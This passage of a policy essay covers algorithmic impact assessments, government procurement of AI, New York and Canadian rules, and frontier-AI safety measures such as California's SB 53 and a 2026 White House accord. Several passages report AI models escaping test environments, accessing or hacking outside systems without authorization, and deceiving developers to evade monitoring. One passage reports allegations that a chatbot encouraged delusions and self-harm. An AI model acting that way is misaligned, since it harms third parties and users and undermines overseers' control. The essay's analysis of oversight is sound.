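The algorithmic impact assessments in the Senate testimony were for companies' products. Four of Richardson's AI Now colleagues had already set out a procedure for public agencies in April 2018, and the shadow report adopted much of it. Taken together, the two versions work as follows:

1. The agency publishes its definition of an ADS and a list of the systems it uses or plans to acquire.
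2. Before buying or building a system, it assesses the likely effects on fairness, bias, privacy and civil rights.
3. It publishes a draft and invites comments from the public.
4. Outside researchers get access to relevant data so that they can look for problems the agency missed.
5. The agency responds to the comments and publishes a final version.
6. People can challenge an inadequate assessment, and the agency repeats the process at regular intervals.

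The outside checks matter because an agency that already wants a system has little reason to look hard for faults in it.

Canada's federal government relies more on departments to score their own systems. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, departments complete an online questionnaire about a system's design, data and effects. Answers about risk produce a raw score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Answers about safeguards, such as consultation and data quality, produce a separate mitigation score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces the raw score by 15%. The final score puts the system in one of four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%. Software can decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

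The deduction can change what the law requires, and the department supplies the answers that determine both the raw score and the deduction. A system with a raw score of 56% belongs in Level III. If the department reports strong safeguards, the score falls to 47.6% and the system drops to Level II, where no human needs to make the decision.

Researchers have found gaps in the Canadian scheme's coverage and enforcement. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed out in 2021 that the directive gives individuals no rights they can enforce in court and that, at the time, it covered only services to the public, not internal matters such as hiring. The government has since extended it to internal services. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, when the official public record held fewer than twenty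 assessments. This comparison overstates non-compliance, because the directive exempts older systems and tools that play no part in decisions about people. But it does suggest that most government automation escapes assessment. Neither piece of research establishes whether an assessment makes a system fairer.

### The procurement guide

Procurement is how a government chooses, contracts for and pays for products and services. It gives an agency leverage over a vendor, but the agency loses most of that leverage after signing the contract. Richardson's *Best Practices for Government Procurement of Data-Driven Technologies* (2021) is a short guide to using that leverage without waiting for new legislation.

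The guide starts with questions for procurement staff to answer in writing before the agency chooses a product: what problem the technology would solve, whether the agency already has something that does the job, who is paying, and whether anyone has assessed the risks. Richardson warns that an agency may want a product mainly because a vendor's sales team has pitched it.

The answers should determine which procurement method the government uses. An agency that doesn't yet understand its options can issue a request for information without committing to anything. If the product's risks or usefulness are uncertain, it can run a pilot where local rules allow one. A request for proposals suits an agency that has a goal but no exact specification, and it leaves room to negotiate. An invitation to bid suits a buyer that knows exactly what it wants and cares mostly about price. A city that used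 one to buy predictive policing software would give up its chance to negotiate over audits.

The contract terms come next:

- **Audit:** The agency should ask for any earlier tests of the product and for permission to publish them. If the vendor has none to share, it should consider writing a right to audit into the contract.
- **Data ownership:** The contract should settle who owns the data, whether the vendor may use them for other business, and what the agency gets back when the contract ends.
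- **Liability:** The agency should establish who pays if the system fails or causes harm, and check for clauses that shift the vendor's legal costs to the government or disclaim any promise that the product works.

The shadow report was firmer on the last point. It told agencies not to sign contracts that made them cover vendors' legal liabilities, and to insist on waivers of trade secrecy. The guide consists mostly of questions, and like the ethics principles Richardson criticizes, it carries no penalty for officials who ignore it. But an agency that follows the advice gets a contract it can enforce in court, though the people affected by its software usually can't enforce that contract themselves.

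Procurement checks also miss free products. Palantir gave New Orleans its software, so officials had no ordinary purchase during which to ask these questions.

### Staff, paperwork and audits

All three instruments need people who can judge the answers, because a vendor's test results are of little use to an agency where nobody can interpret them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force accepted that agencies would need more money and technical staff, and the shadow report recommended annual funding to explain systems to the public. Yet Mayor Eric Adams's administration cut the algorithms officer's post in 2022 and gave its duties to a new technology office, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

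New York's separate law on hiring tools supports the worry about paperwork. It requires employers that use certain automated tools to publish an annual bias audit. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools meet its definition, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking it. This is strong evidence for Richardson's view that definitions decide whether a law works, but it also counts against relying on disclosure without an inspector.

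AI Now itself had changed its emphasis by then. In the institute's 2023 report on the industry, its directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, wrote that audits should not be the primary policy response to harmful AI. They argued that auditors had no settled standards and that audits tend to treat harm as a technical fault a company can repair. They also feared that audits would strengthen the largest firms and leave the public to prove harm. Kak and West preferred requiring companies to show that their products were safe and prohibiting some uses outright.

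Richardson had left AI Now in 2020, but Kak had contributed to the shadow report and joined the workshops on definitions. The criticism applies most strongly to the Canadian questionnaire and the procurement guide, because an agency can complete every step and still buy a harmful system. It applies less to the shadow report, which combined audits with a duty to stop using harmful systems and a right to sue, neither of which New York adopted.

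### City and federal rules in late 2026

New York eventually got its list through Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires each agency to report every year on the algorithmic tools it has used, including their purpose, the data they use and any outside vendor. Much like Richardson's narrow definition, the law's definition depends on whether a tool materially affects the public's rights, benefits or safety, but it also excludes basic processes such as spreadsheets. On a strict reading, that exclusion could leave out a formula like Idaho's. The law provides no power to stop a system, and in February 2023 the state comptroller found that the city still lacked an effective framework for governing AI.

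The council tried again in November 2025 with three bills known as the GUARD Act. They create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to review agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints, require citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation, and make the office publish a list of the systems it has assessed before use. The New York City Council (2025) described these as "enforceable standards", in contrast to the Adams administration's voluntary guidance. The NYCLU had opposed earlier drafts for lacking clear requirements and had asked for impact assessments (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz*, 2024). Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told the council in October 2025 that the bills still did not specify audit criteria.

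City & State (2026) reported in July that the city was overdue in creating the office. By then Zohran Mamdani was mayor, and Richardson had been an adviser in the Mayor's Office for four months. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) calls for another study, a report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

State law may add a duty to assess automated tools. BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025) lists an act, signed that December, requiring government agencies to conduct impact assessments and disclose their automated tools. The legislature changed the same parts of state law two months later. The summary in BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026) mentions employment tools and local governments but not impact assessments, so the change may have removed that duty.

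Federal agencies work under firmer purchasing rules, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024 and the Trump administration replaced in April 2025. The newer rules direct agencies to settle data ownership in their contracts, stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and remain able to test products and change suppliers. A companion memo requires testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" AI, a category that overlaps heavily with Richardson's narrow definition. The memo gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that fell short, but an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

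In December 2025 the White House budget office added contract terms for language models to carry out Trump's July order against "woke AI". Vendors must commit to "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking those terms may have to pay for the removal of its product. This penalty is heavier than any in Richardson's guide, and it serves a purpose she did not propose. Presidents can impose such terms, or remove a predecessor's, without Congress.

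## Where the accountability argument meets safety-focused policy

New York's task force dealt with software that city agencies already used. Since 2023, a growing share of AI policy has dealt with severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack or a system its developers can no longer control. Supporters of this safety-focused policy often want the same legal tools as Richardson, but they disagree with some of Richardson's former colleagues about which dangers should come first and who benefits when politicians discuss catastrophe.

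### What Richardson has said

Richardson does not appear to have spoken publicly, up to late 2026, about human extinction, loss of control or other catastrophic risks from AI, so neither camp can claim her support. Her 2022 article on automated decision systems comes closest to the subject when it discusses how AI is defined. It quotes *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), by P. M. Krafft and colleagues, which surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents. Researchers preferred to define AI by what a system does, while policymakers compared it with human thought and behaviour. A definition based on human comparison suits machines that don't yet exist and can miss a benefits formula that is already cutting people's care. Krafft and colleagues warned that regulators may therefore worry about future technology at the expense of systems in use.

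This warning is about priorities and doesn't imply that future dangers are unreal. Richardson wanted "greater public scrutiny and immediate regulation" of the systems governments already had.

The same article gives an example that doesn't fit neatly into either camp. It cites *The Fires*, Joe Flood's history of a computer model that New York used to choose which fire companies it could close without slowing its response to fires. According to Richardson, the model failed, and the fires that followed killed and displaced thousands of people. Arson and budget cuts also contributed, but the case suggests that the scale of a disaster can depend as much on where a government uses a system as on how capable the system is.

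In a 2024 interview for TechCrunch's *Women in AI*, Richardson, then senior counsel at Mastercard, discussed responsible AI in industry. She stressed that users need to understand what an AI product can and cannot do, and that it was uncertain whether current or proposed laws would resolve disputes over AI. She wanted clear principles, policies and standards for responsible development, and suggested that investors could define what counts as responsible and act when a company falls short.

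Investors can impose consequences by withdrawing their money, but they have no duty to publish what they find, and they profit when a risky product sells. The advice to investors is milder than anything in the Senate testimony, but that difference means little because the advice is compatible with a demand for binding law.

### The dispute over distant risks

AI Now took a firmer position after Richardson left. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that debate about dangerous uses of large models had focused on the hypothetical risk that they would help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and to select targets, where errors kill civilians. On this view, a company can look responsible by testing its model for an unlikely misuse while selling the same technology for a dangerous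 use.

There is some evidence that a company can warn of distant risks while lobbying against more immediate rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 from automatically counting as high-risk under the AI Act. Both positions suited a company that could afford a licence and did not want liability for what its customers built. This doesn't show that Altman's warnings were insincere, and many people who share his concerns have no stake in any AI company.

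Safety advocates reply that the laws civil rights lawyers rely on were made for other problems. Disparate impact law compares how groups fare under a decision, and consumer law deals mainly with deceived or injured customers. Neither helps much when a model under test breaks into someone else's computer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents too. The main federal law on hacking punishes intentional access, which is hard to attribute to a company whose model did something the company had not planned.

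Ordinary liability also weakens as the possible damage grows. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and it has too little reason to spend on prevention. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts could correct this by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that might easily have been far worse. Others prefer rules that apply before release.

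In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked governments to protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, give outside auditors deep access to models and make developers demonstrate safety. Much of this resembles AI Now's position. A year earlier, its directors had argued against relying on audits and called for companies to prove their products safe. The two camps disagree more about which harms matter than about how to regulate.

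Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested at least part of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society (such as bias), or its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In all conditions, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

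This is good evidence against the simple version of the charge, that fear of one danger reduces fear of another. But it barely weakens AI Now's version, because a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of lobbying, and the public doesn't decide which bills get a hearing. Legislators have limited time, and their attention may work differently from a survey respondent's.

California offers a small test of that too, with a mixed result. In late September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and two days later the state's new civil rights rules on automated hiring decisions took effect. But in October Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill to restrict automated decisions by employers, calling its requirements too broad. Nothing in his stated reasons suggests that the focus on catastrophic risk led to the veto.

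### The 2019 proposals in newer form

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control.

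The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with the heads of six AI companies on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the other three layers.

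| Measure | Asked for in 2019 | SB 53 | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | Expert review by a revived Office of Technology Assessment; published impact assessments | Developer publishes a report on each new frontier model by the time of release; no government approval | Company monitors its own models during training and deployment |
| Whistleblower protection | Stronger protection for employees who report unethical or unlawful uses of AI | Protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks; large developers must run an anonymous channel | Not among the four layers |
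| Disclosure | Names of technologies and vendors behind decisions about consumers; account of data and components | Large developers publish a safety framework; developers report serious incidents to a state office | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| Outside audit | Waiver of trade secrecy claims that hinder oversight | Companies describe their use of outside evaluators; no audit required | External auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |

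California's SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. If it breaks the framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. AI Now complained in 2018 that companies faced no consequence for departing from their ethics codes, and SB 53 supplies one. The maximum penalty per violation is modest, at 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. The company also still decides how demanding its framework will be.

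SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Richardson had asked for trade secrecy waivers because companies used secrecy to block regulators' scrutiny. SB 53 makes concessions to both sides, but lets the company make the first decision about what to withhold.

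Whistleblower protection has become more relevant since 2019. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under SB 53, an employee who handles such risks could take a warning to the authorities if the danger met the statute's threshold, but the law would not help an engineer who found that a hiring product rejected women.

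Even the incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026 might fall outside SB 53's reporting rules. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident in which a model entered a third party's system without hurting anyone might not qualify. Richardson tested her definitions on teacher evaluation systems and gang databases, but SB 53 raises much the same difficulty, because a narrow definition can keep a regulator from learning about the events that would help it write a better one.

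### The Accord and the accountability test

Richardson does not appear to have commented on the Accord, so the analysis below should not be taken as Richardson's view. It covers who can demand information, who judges, and what happens after a breach.

The Accord gives no outside body a right to information. Auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, and none of the four layers obliges a company to publish the findings or give them to an agency. The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, but it kept the text confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to release it. A secret review may inform officials, but it doesn't help a court, a legislature or a member of the public find out whether those officials did their job.

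The companies also have great influence over who judges them and by what standard. Each chooses its own auditor, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the Accord. Richardson's 2019 example of company-paid food inspectors applies to these auditors. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but US law makes those auditors liable for certain failures. A public board also inspects financial auditors' work, while AI evaluators answer to no comparable board.

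The Accord states no consequences for breaking it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies did accept dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. No date is set for an auditor to finish. The promise on board oversight is weaker still, since the White House wrote only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

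Existing consumer protection law could make some AI safety promises enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the White House's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has long treated breaking a privacy policy as deception. A company that advertised an independent safety audit but never commissioned one would run a similar risk. This use of the law is close to what AI Now proposed in its recommendation on truth in advertising. The commission would find it much harder to enforce a vague promise of "robust" controls.

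Company law might help hold the board committee accountable. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings in bad faith. Written reports from an auditor would make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a problem. But these suits exist to protect the company, so any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the people its model harmed.

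Supporters can fairly say that the Accord took effect immediately and that Congress had nothing comparable ready. It also leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies sometimes restrain themselves without an order, as Amazon did with its hiring tool. Rugaber and colleagues report that, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the Accord as an attempt to balance innovation and regulation.

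Outsiders still depend on the company to tell them whether it has shown restraint. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. As written, the Accord meets none of the three parts of the accountability test. It could become useful if Congress makes the audits compulsory and gives an agency the results.

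### Principles from a sympathetic government

A government committed to civil rights can also produce unenforceable principles, as President Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy did in October 2022 with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Richardson's role in that office covered AI policy, but she had left eight months earlier, and her role does not establish that she wrote any of the document.

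The Blueprint sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Its content is close to Richardson's published proposals. It calls for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and plain notice when an automated system affects a person. It also allows for a review to conclude that nobody should deploy the system, which the Accord's four layers do not spell out. Yet the Blueprint is expressly non-binding. It describes fair treatment for a tenant rejected by screening software but gives the tenant no right to obtain records, no agency to complain to and no claim to bring.

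By the report's definition, this makes the Blueprint a set of ethics principles, although its contents are better than a typical company code's. It did have some influence. In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office required federal agencies to adopt several of the same ideas, including impact assessments and human review. Trump's officials replaced the memo in 2025 but kept some of the safeguards. Private companies could still ignore the Blueprint unless another law already bound them. This history supports the case for principles as a first draft of law, but it also shows that the people they are meant to protect may wait a long time for the law itself.

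### Ordinary law against AI companies

Two lawsuits filed in autumn 2026 rely on laws that already bind AI companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

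These are allegations, but they suit consumer law well because the attorneys general can compare what OpenAI told customers with what the product did, and identify people who were hurt. If the cases survive early challenges, the states can demand internal test results and safety warnings under court supervision. That would give them much of the access Richardson wanted Congress to create, but only after the alleged injuries and only for matters relevant to the claims.

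The second suit tries to use ordinary law before a catastrophe happens. On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

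Such warnings are easy to find, partly because other laws let investors sue companies that omit serious risks when selling shares. According to Basu, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus for investors.

The plaintiffs still face obstacles that the attorneys general do not. California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an association could qualify by diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that developing a frontier model is itself unfair, even though the worst harm has not happened and experts disagree about its probability. An admission that a technology might be catastrophic also does not prove that a particular company's conduct is unlawful.

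The remedy may be the hardest part. Judges regularly order companies to stop a misleading advertisement or a specific sales practice, but an order to stop frontier development would require a court to define which models count as frontier, supervise research inside several companies and decide what safety evidence would let them resume. Legislators could assign those tasks to a specialist agency, while a California trial judge would have to start from a statute written for unfair competition.
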